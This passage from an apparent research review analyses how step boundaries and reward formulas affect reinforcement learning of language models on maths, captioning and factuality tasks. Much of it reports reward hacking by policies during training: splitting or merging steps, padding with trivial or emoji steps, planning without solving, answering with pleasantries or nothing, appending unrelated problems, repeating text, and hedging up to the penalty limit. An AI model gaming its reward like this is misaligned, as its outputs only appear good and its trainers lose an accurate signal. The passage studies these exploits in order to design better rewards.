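They also give a real example in which a model had to value 24 maple trees at $300 each and 600 pines at $200 each. It wrote 600 × $300 for the maples, and its confidence dropped at the 6. The next line made the matching error, 24 × $200 for the pines, but no token in it had a probability below 90%. A judge that checked each line against the question would mark both wrong. Guo and colleagues expect the chance of success to barely change over the second line, so their method would assign it almost no blame.

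### Boundaries for choosing among answers

Liu and colleagues used their cuts to train a process reward model. They gave the steps Monte Carlo labels, counting a step as good if any of eight continuations reached the right answer. The reward model then picked one of 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, judging a solution by its lowest step score. To test the boundaries, they also had finished reward models score solutions at five random positions:

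| Reward model | Usual positions | Accuracy, usual positions | Accuracy, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama | Low confidence | 90.45% | 90.22% |
| ER-PRM, Llama | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral | Low confidence | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd, Mistral | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |

Moving the scoring positions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and the standard error of each score is almost a point. The exact scoring positions seem to matter little for this task once a reward model is trained. AdaptiveStep beat the line-break model built on Llama but not the one built on Mistral. These comparisons don't show which boundaries are better for training a reward model, because the models' training data also differed.

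AdaptiveStep's reward model can also guide a language model as it writes a solution, by choosing among the most likely tokens wherever the language model is unsure. With MetaMath-Mistral, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.1% to 79.5%, whereas guidance from Math-Shepherd lowered it to 75.7%. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 28.6% with AdaptiveStep and to 27.6% with Math-Shepherd. On 175 programming problems, a model guided by AdaptiveStep solved three more than the unguided model.

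The training data for AdaptiveStep cost less than 70% as much as the data for either of the other reward models. Part of the saving came from using one model and fewer continuations, but drawing fewer boundaries can also reduce costs. The programming solutions averaged 14.4 lines but only 5.69 AdaptiveStep steps, so there were about 60% fewer steps to label than if each line were a step. All the accuracy gains came from choosing answers or tokens at test time. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy on these rewards, so their experiments don't show how the boundaries affect what a model learns to write.

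Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, also studied the selection of answers. They cut solutions at blank lines, measured the average entropy of each step, and picked one of five solutions by how the entropy changed. Solutions with few sudden jumps between neighbouring steps tended to be right more often, as did those with an uneven spread of entropy overall. To check whether this depended on the line-break rule, they repeated the selection with windows of 2,048 tokens and with cuts at words such as "But" and "Wait". Each check covered nine combinations of model and test, with 30 questions per test and one random seed:

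| Selection rule | 2,048-token windows | Discourse words |
|---|---|---|
| Few sudden jumps | Tied in all 9 | Better in 7, worse in 2 |
| Uneven spread | Better in 8, worse in 1 | Better in 4, tied in 2, worse in 3 |

Here "better" means the rule picked more right answers than its opposite. These counts only partly support Gwak and colleagues' conclusion that their findings are robust to the choice of boundaries. The nine ties probably come from the definition of a jump, which is a change more than three standard deviations from the average change. With ten or fewer changes, none can be that far from the average, so a solution needs at least eleven changes, and therefore twelve windows (more than 22,500 tokens), to contain a jump. The second finding holds with the long windows but mostly disappears with discourse words. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so several of the individual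 differences may be due to chance.

### Boundaries during training

Guo, Ding, Song and their colleagues all compared boundaries while training a policy, but none of them changed only the boundaries.

Guo and colleagues estimated the chance of success at each boundary from nine continuations and used the change from the start to the end of each segment as its advantage. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with segments of 2, 5 or 100 cutpoints. Segments of 2 did slightly better than segments of 5, and segments of 100, which are close to whole responses, did much worse. The shorter segments also used more computation because they needed more continuations.

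With five cutpoints per segment, the cutpoint rule beat both line breaks and segments with a fixed number of tokens, although it used the fewest continuations. Extra sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the result. On a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was only comparable to that of VinePPO, an earlier method that cuts at line breaks, but it needed less computation because it used far fewer boundaries.

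Their test of the mask separates the unit of credit from the choice of which tokens to update:

| Credit | All tokens updated | Only uncertain tokens updated |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segments of five cutpoints | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment credit adds 9.3 points when both methods update every token, but only 3.1 when both update just the uncertain tokens. Much of the gain from segments can therefore be had without them, by updating only the uncertain tokens. Each score has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, so the 9.3-point gap is well outside the test's noise, while the 3.1-point gap is less certain. The standard error doesn't include differences between training runs.

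The largest effect of boundaries comes from Ding and colleagues, who combined a process reward model's score $s_j$ for each segment with the reward $R$ for the final answer:

$$A_t = \frac{s_j - 0.5}{0.289} + R - \bar R$$

Every token in segment $j$ gets this advantage, where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three ways of cutting and tested it on 500 MATH problems:

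| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (four worked examples in the prompt) | 49.8% |
| GRPO, final answers only | 61.2% |
| Step scores, cuts at entropy peaks | 64.4% |
| Step scores, equal segments | 29.8% |
| Step scores, random cuts | 2.4% |

The model solved 16 more problems when steps were cut at entropy peaks than with plain GRPO, but each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference is within the range of chance. The other two results are far outside that range, and training with those cuts made the model much worse than it was before.

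Ding and colleagues suggest that arbitrary segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any reward for the segment is partly wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO rewards complete responses, which mix them even more, and it still reached 61.2%. Another possible explanation is that the reward model gives low scores to text that stops halfway through an expression. If rewards are +1 or −1 and half the answers in a group are right, a right answer gets +1 from the second part of the formula. A segment score of 0.2 contributes −1.04, for a total of −0.04, so training would slightly discourage that segment even though the answer is correct. Segment scores from the failed runs would test this explanation, but Ding and colleagues didn't report them.

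The comparison has two other weaknesses. Random and equal cuts always make six segments, while the entropy rule makes fewer when peaks are close together. Training with entropy boundaries was also fragile. When Ding and colleagues changed only the normalisation, accuracy reached 64.0% and then fell to nearly zero after the sixth epoch. In the search-agent experiments of Kumar and colleagues, which kept the number of cuts fixed, random cuts lowered scores by about six points but didn't make training collapse.

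Song and colleagues used boundaries for a different purpose, to discourage overlong reasoning. Their method counts the segments in each response and penalises responses with more segments than others in the group, with larger penalties for short segments than for long ones. They tested it with GRPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm:

| Algorithm | Boundaries | Accuracy | Average tokens |
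|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | No segment penalty | 64.81% | 3,513 |
| REINFORCE | Keywords | 64.72% | 3,477 |
| REINFORCE | Low confidence | 64.91% | 3,415 |
| GRPO | No segment penalty | 64.91% | 3,643 |
| GRPO | Keywords | 64.63% | 3,427 |
| GRPO | Low confidence | 64.81% | 3,405 |

The test had 1,080 answers, so the two kinds of boundary differ by only two correct answers under each algorithm. The training curves differed more. Under REINFORCE, responses grew steadily shorter with keyword boundaries, while accuracy and length both rose, fell and rose again with confidence boundaries. The table doesn't show this difference because it gives only the most accurate checkpoint from each run. Song and colleagues also made the penalty twice as strong for keywords (a weight of 0.005 instead of 0.0025), so the boundaries may not be why length recovered in only one of the runs.

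*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that divided reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, with step rewards from a language-model judge, from matching intermediate values and from entropy. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal on any of the three model sizes or either of the two datasets. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of designing a suitable reward for each step, since a plausible reward for linear algebra looked very different from one for logical inference.

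## Filler, step splitting and step merging

When a blank line or a tag starts a new step, the policy controls how many steps its solution has. If the reward depends on that number, the policy can increase its reward by splitting steps, merging them or adding filler steps, without improving the mathematics. The same reward model can push the policy towards more steps or towards a single step, depending on the formula used to compute the reward.

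### Splitting steps to raise the share marked correct

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (*ScalePRM*, 2025) compared four rewards that use the same reward model. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 113,000 solutions with each step enclosed in tags, so the model marked its own step boundaries in later training. The reward model is a language model that writes a short check of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict $y$ on the whole solution (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO, comparing 16 solutions to each problem.

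The process-aware reward is just the verdict, $r = y$. The step-augmented reward mixes in the share of steps marked correct, $k$ out of $n$:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Selective advantage starts from the verdict's advantage $A$ and drops it wherever the mark on a step disagrees with it:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A \ge 0 \text{ and the step is correct, or } A < 0 \text{ and the step is incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

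The global step-reward gives each step in a solution of $K$ steps a reward of $c_j/K$, where $c_j$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. It normalises these rewards with one mean $\mu$ and one standard deviation $\sigma$ for all the steps in the group. A token in step $m$ then gets

$$A_t = 0.8\,A + 0.2\sum_{j=m}^{K}\frac{c_j/K-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests (MATH-500 and two years of AIME):

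| Reward | Accuracy | How the policy exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Process-aware | 41.13% | Appended other problems, until format rules stopped it |
| Step-augmented | Lowest of the four | Split steps |
| Selective advantage | 44.0% | Split steps, without a step penalty |
| Global step-reward | 41.19% | Merged all steps into one, without a step penalty |

If a solution contains a mistake, the step-augmented reward increases when the model splits correct steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and two are wrong, so that $k/n$ is 0.8. If the model cuts each of the eight correct steps in two, the share becomes 16/18, or 0.89, and the reward rises by 0.036. This gain is small next to the 0.6 for the verdict, but it matters when all 16 solutions in the group get the same verdict, because then only their step shares distinguish them and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If half the group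 has the lower reward and half the higher one, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong and half right.

During training, the average number of steps and the reward rose together. Rahman and colleagues give an example in which the model has to add up the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Its solution had 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at step 270, and both solutions reached the correct answer of 70. The earlier solution converted "17" from base $b$ in one step. The later one took three steps, first introducing the number, then writing it as $1 \cdot b + 7$, and then simplifying this to $b + 7$. The later solution also wrongly listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and ruled it out two steps later, a mistake the shorter solution avoided.

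The splitting under selective advantage is harder to explain, because the formula has no term that rewards adding steps. Rahman and colleagues found that their reward model struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. Most of the steps in a rejected solution then go unpenalized. If the reward model finds two errors in ten steps, a fifth of the steps get a negative advantage, but if it finds two in forty, only a twentieth do. Accepted solutions keep their positive advantage on nearly every step. GRPO's division by response length may add to the effect.

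The accuracies don't show which formula is best. One more correct answer on either AIME test raises the average by 1.1 points, so selective advantage leads by fewer than three AIME questions. In its main results, *ScalePRM* also reports 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% for the process-aware reward on the same three tests, and the average of 45.1% is higher than selective advantage's. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the runs for selective advantage and the global step-reward presumably used the step penalties, and Rahman and colleagues don't specify the form or size of those penalties.

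Other methods also reward the share of steps that are correct. One, described in *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), rewards a wrong solution according to the fraction of its steps that come before the first error. The paper's own method, VPPO, gives a single fixed reward at the end of the correct opening, so cutting that opening into more steps doesn't raise the total. Developers can also limit the number of units directly. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) sets a target number of steps and merges short neighbouring steps in any response that exceeds it, after which extra blank lines can't create extra units.

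### Merging steps to avoid a repeated subtraction

Under the global step-reward, the policy put its entire solution inside one pair of tags. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division by the number of steps, which gives a single correct step a reward of 1 and each of four correct steps only 0.25. Division alone doesn't favour merging, because four rewards of 0.25 also add up to 1. Merging gains an advantage when the algorithm subtracts the average.

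Suppose a group contains just two solutions, both entirely correct, one with a single step and the other with four. The five step rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3:

| Solution | Reward per step | Normalised | Sum from the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1.00 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Four steps | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The mean is subtracted four times from the four-step solution but only once from the one-step solution. The reward model made this worse. It divided the single tagged step into parts but usually marked the first part correct, and that mark counted for the whole solution.

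Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with a different formula in *Stop Summation*. Their method, PURE, starts a new step at each blank line and scores the steps with a process reward model trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. One version subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from each step's reward, which penalised responses with more steps.

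The model learned to stop writing blank lines and produced one very long step. In one example, asked to find the median to the base of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32, it placed the corners so that one of the equal sides was only 32 long, and answered $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30. The text otherwise looks like an ordinary worked solution, so merging steps doesn't necessarily shorten a response. But the reward model can then give only one score to the mistake and all the correct text around it.

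To fix this, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the baseline once from each token's total credit instead of once per step. They also divided by the maximum response length when computing the baseline, so it no longer depends on how many steps or tokens a response has.

A fall in the number of step markers may have a cause other than the policy exploiting a step reward. In *ExpRL* (2026), the headings that separated steps nearly disappeared during training with process rewards. The paper attributes most of this to a limit on response length, because a run without the limit kept a much wider range of step counts. That run also used a different version of the model, so the length limit may not explain the whole difference.

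### Adding steps to a sum

Summing step scores rewards padding. In 2024, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* documented how far a policy could exploit this. The researchers used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reward was 5 for a correct answer, plus a score between 0 and 1 from a process reward model for each step.

When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. It went on to write single words and emoji. Its total reward was 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps. The reward model gave the last few steps, which were among the worst, only 0.12 to 0.20, but these scores were still positive, so each step added to the total. Summing step scores can therefore encourage filler even when the reward model ranks it below real reasoning,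 unless filler scores zero or less.

The researchers tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and removes anything positive:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Most steps then get zero and poor ones a negative reward, so extra steps can only lower the total. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own and gives the last step nothing:

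$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = r_k - r_{k+1} \quad (k < K-1), \qquad r_{K-1}^{\text{delta}} = r_{K-1}, \qquad r_K^{\text{delta}} = 0$$

The process rewards for a whole solution now add up to the score of its first step, however many steps follow. This gives accuracy on MATH, all with the reward for correct answers included:

| Process reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| None | 30.58% |
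| Summed scores, after one epoch | 11.16% |
| Normalised scores, after two epochs | 29.66% |
| Normalised scores, after five epochs | 12.36% |
| Clip | 30.30% |
| Delta | 30.68% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% |

The remedies clearly prevent the damage. It is less clear that they improve on a reward for correct answers alone, because the best result is only 0.86 points higher, about one standard error of the difference. Delta alone also leaves a small incentive to keep writing. A token gets credit for rewards from its own step onwards, and under Delta these add up to that step's score, while the last step gets no process credit. Adding another well-scored step can therefore bring more credit than finishing. Clipping the scores before applying Delta removes this incentive, because no score can then exceed zero.

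The researchers also calculated rewards for artificial solutions with nonsense at the end, a repeated middle step or a repeated last sentence. With a fixed penalty per step, such solutions could still score higher than the correct original, because any step that scores more than the penalty raises the total reward. Dividing by length failed when the last sentence was repeated enough times.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 from a response if the judge finds its reasoning repetitive. The penalty applies only when the model fails to reach the exact answer, so it doesn't discourage repetition in correct solutions.

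### Planning without solving, and credit from the worst step

In PURE, summing the step scores led to filler that looked more like real work. The reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and lower scores to steps that carried it out, where mistakes are possible. When asked to add three trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps with headings about which identities might help, but never calculated anything.

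Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that the worst step determines the value of the response. All steps up to the worst one share its score, and later steps get nothing. To implement this without changing the training code, they reweight each step's score:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small temperature $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. The table applies both rules to scores from one of their training examples, a problem about rotating a complex number. Each token's credit is the sum of the rewards from its own step onwards, before any baseline, and the last column uses their training setting of $T = 0.1$:

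| Step | Content | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

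The sum makes planning more likely and solving less likely, even where a solving step scored 0.90. The minimum makes every step up to the worst one less likely, much as a wrong final answer would under outcome supervision.

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not the model also got rewards for correct answers. By step 80, average accuracy over five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With the minimum score instead of the sum, the best checkpoint reached 49.3% using process rewards alone, compared with 48.3% using only rewards for correct answers. Runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

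These runs don't show that taking the minimum is what helps. The weights in the formula add up to 1 at any temperature, so the total is always a weighted average of the scores and can't grow with the number of steps. At $T = 1$, which is much closer to a plain average, a shorter run on another base model averaged 42.8%, above its starting point of 38.6%. At $T = 0.01$, the closest to a true minimum, the result was also 42.8%, while $T = 0.1$ gave 45.6%. A run with the plain average would show how much of the stability comes from limiting the total. The sum also produces larger rewards, which count for more against the KL penalty, so the comparison would need to match the scale of the rewards.

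Using the minimum doesn't remove the incentive to stop before solving, either. If the model in the example had stopped after step 3, its minimum would have risen from −0.70 to 0.75, while the sum would have risen only from 2.54 to 2.71. The minimum does remove the reward for each additional planning step, which a policy can discover by writing slightly more of what it already writes. To exploit the minimum, it has to find responses that avoid risky steps altogether.

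### Empty responses and other errors of the judge

In the PURE run that used only process rewards, the rate of correct answers dropped sharply at step 270 while the process reward kept rising. The model had begun to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the process reward model. They explain that the reward model reads from left to right, so a step's score doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. A polite remark contains no mathematical error, and when it is the only step, its score is also the minimum across the response.

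Mixing in a few known answers prevented this in their main runs. They supplied correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and used process rewards on all of them:

| Base model | Process rewards | Correct answers | Process rewards and 10% answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

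The mixture scored highest on all three models, but its largest gain, on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, came mostly from one small test. On AMC23, which has 40 questions, that model solved 33 with the mixture and 24 with each of the alternatives. Over the other four tests, it averaged 46.0% with the mixture and 45.3% with either reward alone, so the known answers improved accuracy less than stability here.

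They also failed to prevent repetition, another kind of filler. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365. The first long, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers had appeared four steps earlier. The answer checker gave them full reward, and the policy adopted the pattern within a few updates. The researchers then gave zero reward to repetitive responses that a text-matching function could detect, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

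Rahman and colleagues saw an even cruder exploit, which did not depend on step boundaries because the policy received a single reward for the whole response. After failing the problem it was given, the policy added an unrelated problem that it could solve, such as multiplying a small matrix by −½. The reward model scored the added problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Requiring a single answer with no text after it stopped the exploit.

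### Paying for progress

Another way to discourage filler is to reward a step only for changing the chance of success. In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut solutions at sentences containing words such as "however", "so" and "wait". At each cut, they stopped the model's reasoning, had it answer several times, and measured the share of correct answers. The basic reward applies the prefix-difference rule to that share, so a repetitive step that leaves the share unchanged gets no reward.

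Many useful steps also earn nothing under this rule, because they prepare for a later gain. Yue and colleagues therefore give a step with almost no change part of the next substantial change, if that change comes within a limited number of steps. A change $q$ steps later counts for $\gamma^q$ of its size. With this addition, the limit on the total no longer holds. With $\gamma = 0.5$, three such steps before a gain of 0.4 would earn 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, raising the total from 0.4 to 0.75.

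In practice the addition made responses shorter. Averaged over six tests, the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model were:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.7% | 9,127 |
| PPO without step rewards | 46.0% | 7,675 |
| Step rewards, changes only | 45.5% | 5,820 |
| Step rewards, with the portion of later changes | 46.2% | 4,502 |
| The same, with a length penalty | 45.3% | 5,004 |

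PPO without step rewards cut response length by 16%, which Yue and colleagues attribute to their format rules. Step rewards cut it by half without reducing accuracy, and adding an explicit length penalty made responses longer again. Step rewards may shorten responses because reasoning models often continue long after they could answer correctly. By then the success rate is close to its maximum, so the next substantial change can only be a drop, and the idle steps before it share the penalty. The incentive to stall before a gain may matter less because stalling is rarer than needless checking.

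Yue and colleagues also counted filler directly, which few of these studies do. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 look for steps that contributed nothing in 500 responses:

| Model | Responses with ineffective steps, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DS-Distill-1.5B | 312 | 126 |
| DeepScaleR | 279 | 132 |

Shorter responses have fewer places for ineffective steps, so some of this drop would occur even if the text were just as padded. If ineffective steps were scattered evenly and independently, shortening alone would leave about 189 and 233 responses with at least one. The observed counts are well below that, which suggests the remaining text also contained less filler. The counts are approximate because DeepSeek-R1 missed some ineffective steps when checked against Yue and colleagues' own annotations.

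*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* goes further. It uses fixed-length steps, so tags and blank lines can't create extra units. It also rewards a step only for raising the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous high, so losing confidence and regaining it earns nothing. Longer responses could still earn slightly more through random variation, because they have more chances to set a new high.

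### Which filler comes from the unit

The exploits have different causes, and the change that stopped each one is the best guide to which cause mattered:

| Behaviour | Main cause | What stopped or delayed it |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of trivial steps | Aggregation rule: a sum of positive scores | Clip or Delta |
| Splitting steps to raise the correct share | Aggregation rule, with boundaries the policy controls | Not tested separately |
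| Splitting under selective advantage | Reward-model error on long solutions | A step penalty |
| One giant step | Normalisation: an average subtracted per step, with boundaries the policy controls | In PURE, a baseline subtracted once per token |
| Planning without solving | Aggregation rule, and a reward model that favours plans | The minimum, for a time |
| Pleasantries and empty responses | Reward-model error | Known answers for 10% of problems |
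| Appended problems | Reward-model error | Format rules |
| Repetition before a correct answer | A checker that ignores the reasoning | Nothing that Cheng and colleagues tried |

Using steps as the unit makes splitting and merging possible, but the formula for combining step scores determines which one raises the reward. Both also require boundaries that the policy can move, whereas a sum of positive scores would reward extra text even if every step had 50 tokens. A missing experiment would compare the step-augmented reward on fixed-length steps and on tagged steps, using the same reward model. If responses still grew longer with fixed-length steps, the policy would be padding its solutions with easy text, and control over the boundaries would explain only the additional growth with tagged steps.

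## Hedging, omission and abstention

Besides adding filler, a model can raise its reward by claiming less. It can leave out a doubtful claim (omission), weaken it with a word such as "possibly" (hedging) or decline to answer (abstention). All three can make an answer more honest. A hedge helps the reader when it matches how likely the claim is to be true, and "I don't know" is better than a confident mistake. They do harm when the model uses them on claims it could have stated correctly.

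Ordinary preference training pushes models towards sounding sure. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put multiple-choice questions to nine language models. Without special instructions, only about 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. Across all their prompts, answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time. Zhou and colleagues identify RLHF as a key cause of this overconfidence, because the people who compare responses are biased against expressions of uncertainty. A reward model fitted to those comparisons can learn the same bias. In a trivia game, readers treated plain statements like confident ones, relying on both about 90% of the time. When the wording was doubtful, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

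Rewards for factuality create the opposite pressure, toward vagueness, because any rule that scores only truth favors vaguer claims, which are less likely to be false. Scoring claims one by one could increase this pressure, or it could encourage the model to be vague only where it is unsure.

### Comparing image captions claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a 32-billion-parameter model to write long descriptions of images. A judge model compares each new caption with a reference caption written by another model and lists the differences, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs. It then checks both versions against the image, because the reference can also be wrong. The judge gives each error a type and a severity, usually rating a false claim as major (a weight of 1.6), an omission as medium (1.25) and a fault of style as minor (1).

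If the judge finds $D$ differences, with weighted errors $E_A$ in the new caption and $E_B$ in the reference, the two versions of the reward are

$$R_{\text{own errors}} = 1-\frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}, \qquad R_{\text{relative}} = \frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{E_A-E_B}{1.6\,D}$$

Suppose the judge finds five differences between the new caption and the reference. The new caption has one false claim and one omission, so $E_A = 2.85$, and the reference has one false claim, so $E_B = 1.6$. The two formulas give rewards of 0.64 and 0.42. If the model adds a true detail that the reference lacks, the judge finds a sixth difference and may count it as an omission by the reference. If it does, the rewards rise to 0.70 and 0.50. Both formulas thus reward extra true detail, which discourages omission. A caption with no differences gets a neutral reward, so the model can't earn full reward by saying nothing the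 judge can compare.

The researchers compared these rewards with a judge that scores the whole caption from 0 to 10. All runs used the same images, judge and starting model. With whole-caption scores, false claims fell quickly, but missing facts rose and the captions became much shorter. The table gives F1 scores, which combine accuracy and coverage, on a separate captioning test:

| Reward | Number of objects | Average of nine categories |
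|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 69.5 |
| Whole-caption score, judge sees the reference | 37.0 | 67.9 |
| Whole-caption score, no reference | 31.1 | 65.8 |
| Claim differences, own errors only | 45.6 | 69.3 |
| Claim differences, relative to the reference | 49.8 | 71.5 |

Judging claims separately thus led to less omission here, but the reward formula mattered at least as much as the unit. The two claim-based rewards use the same judgements yet differ by 2.2 points on average, while the own-errors version beats the whole-caption score with a reference by only 1.4 points. Only the judging is done claim by claim. Each caption still gets a single reward, and all its tokens share one advantage.

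The severity weights had a large effect as well. These results are for the relative reward, with the unit fixed:

| Weights (minor, medium, major) | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Making false claims more expensive than omissions taught the model to leave more out.

Omissions are also harder to measure than false claims. When two judge models counted errors in the same captions, their counts correlated at 0.54 for false claims but only 0.33 for missing facts. Without a human-written caption to compare against, the main judge found barely half as many missing facts. A study that reports only false claims can make a model look better merely because it says less.

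### A penalty on excess hedges

A caption that calls an awning "red or orange" is hard to mark as false. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore tells its judge to count a hedge as an error when the image clearly settles the matter. As a second safeguard, a program counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears", "about" and "hard to tell", along with alternatives such as "A or B", and reduces the finished reward:

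$$R \leftarrow R\cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n-n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of hedges, and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, one for every 90 words. A 270-word caption with six hedges has three too many and keeps 74% of its reward.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| False claims per caption | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.76 | 0.80 |

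The penalty halved the rate of hedging, from about four hedges in a 250-word caption to about two. False claims and omissions hardly changed, so the model could drop many of its hedges without making more mistakes. The remaining rate is just below the 1.11 hedges per 100 words allowed without penalty, which suggests that the policy learned how much hedging would go unpenalized. Because the program counts phrases without using the image, it penalizes an honest "possibly" about a blurred sign as much as an evasive one.

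This ablation shows that the penalty reduces hedging, but not that claim-level judging caused the hedging. Testing that would require the hedging rates of the starting model and the models trained on whole-caption scores, which the researchers did not report.

### All claims true, or a high share of them

In text, an all-or-nothing reward should encourage omission more than a graded one, because a single doubtful claim can forfeit the whole reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Qwen3 models in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. For the all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR, a verifier model checks the complete response against passages retrieved from the web and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. For the graded reward, VeriScore, a model extracts the claims and checks each one, and the reward is the share that the passages support. Both methods use GRPO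 and give every response a single reward.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| | Before | Graded | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| False claims, second long-form test | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA (short factual questions) | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
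| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward taught the model to say less. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything the model dropped was false. Mask-DPO, by contrast, reduced the number of true facts by about a quarter on a biography test. The all-or-nothing reward also left the model's average score intact on general tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming.

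The graded reward damaged the quality of open-ended answers far more. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with it wrote broad statements that were trivially true, or true statements that had little to do with the question. They give examples of such statements but did not count them, though the 12.5-point drop on AlpacaEval is consistent with the pattern. The damage was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter model, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7% to 38.4% with the graded reward and rose to 43.0% with the all-or-nothing one.

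These two rewards differ in more than their grading. VeriScore marks down a claim that the passages don't mention, while Binary RAR objects only to contradictions. A true but obscure detail can therefore lower the graded reward and leave the other unchanged, which would push the model trained on VeriScore towards generalities. Three further versions help to separate the causes:

| Reward | What happened |
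|---|---|
| Share of claims that the passages do not contradict | True but less relevant statements |
| VeriScore turned into pass or fail at 50% | Quality still fell |
| Verifier rates the whole response from 0 to 10 | The model exploited the verifier's taste for certain styles |

The first version removes the difference in how the rewards treat unmentioned claims, and quality still suffered. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward has to be binary and based on the whole response. But a 50% pass mark accepts a response in which half the claims are false, so it is much more lenient than Binary RAR. Testing a reward that extracts the claims and requires every one to be true would show whether strictness is enough, or whether the verifier also has to assess the response as a whole.

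### What an abstention earns

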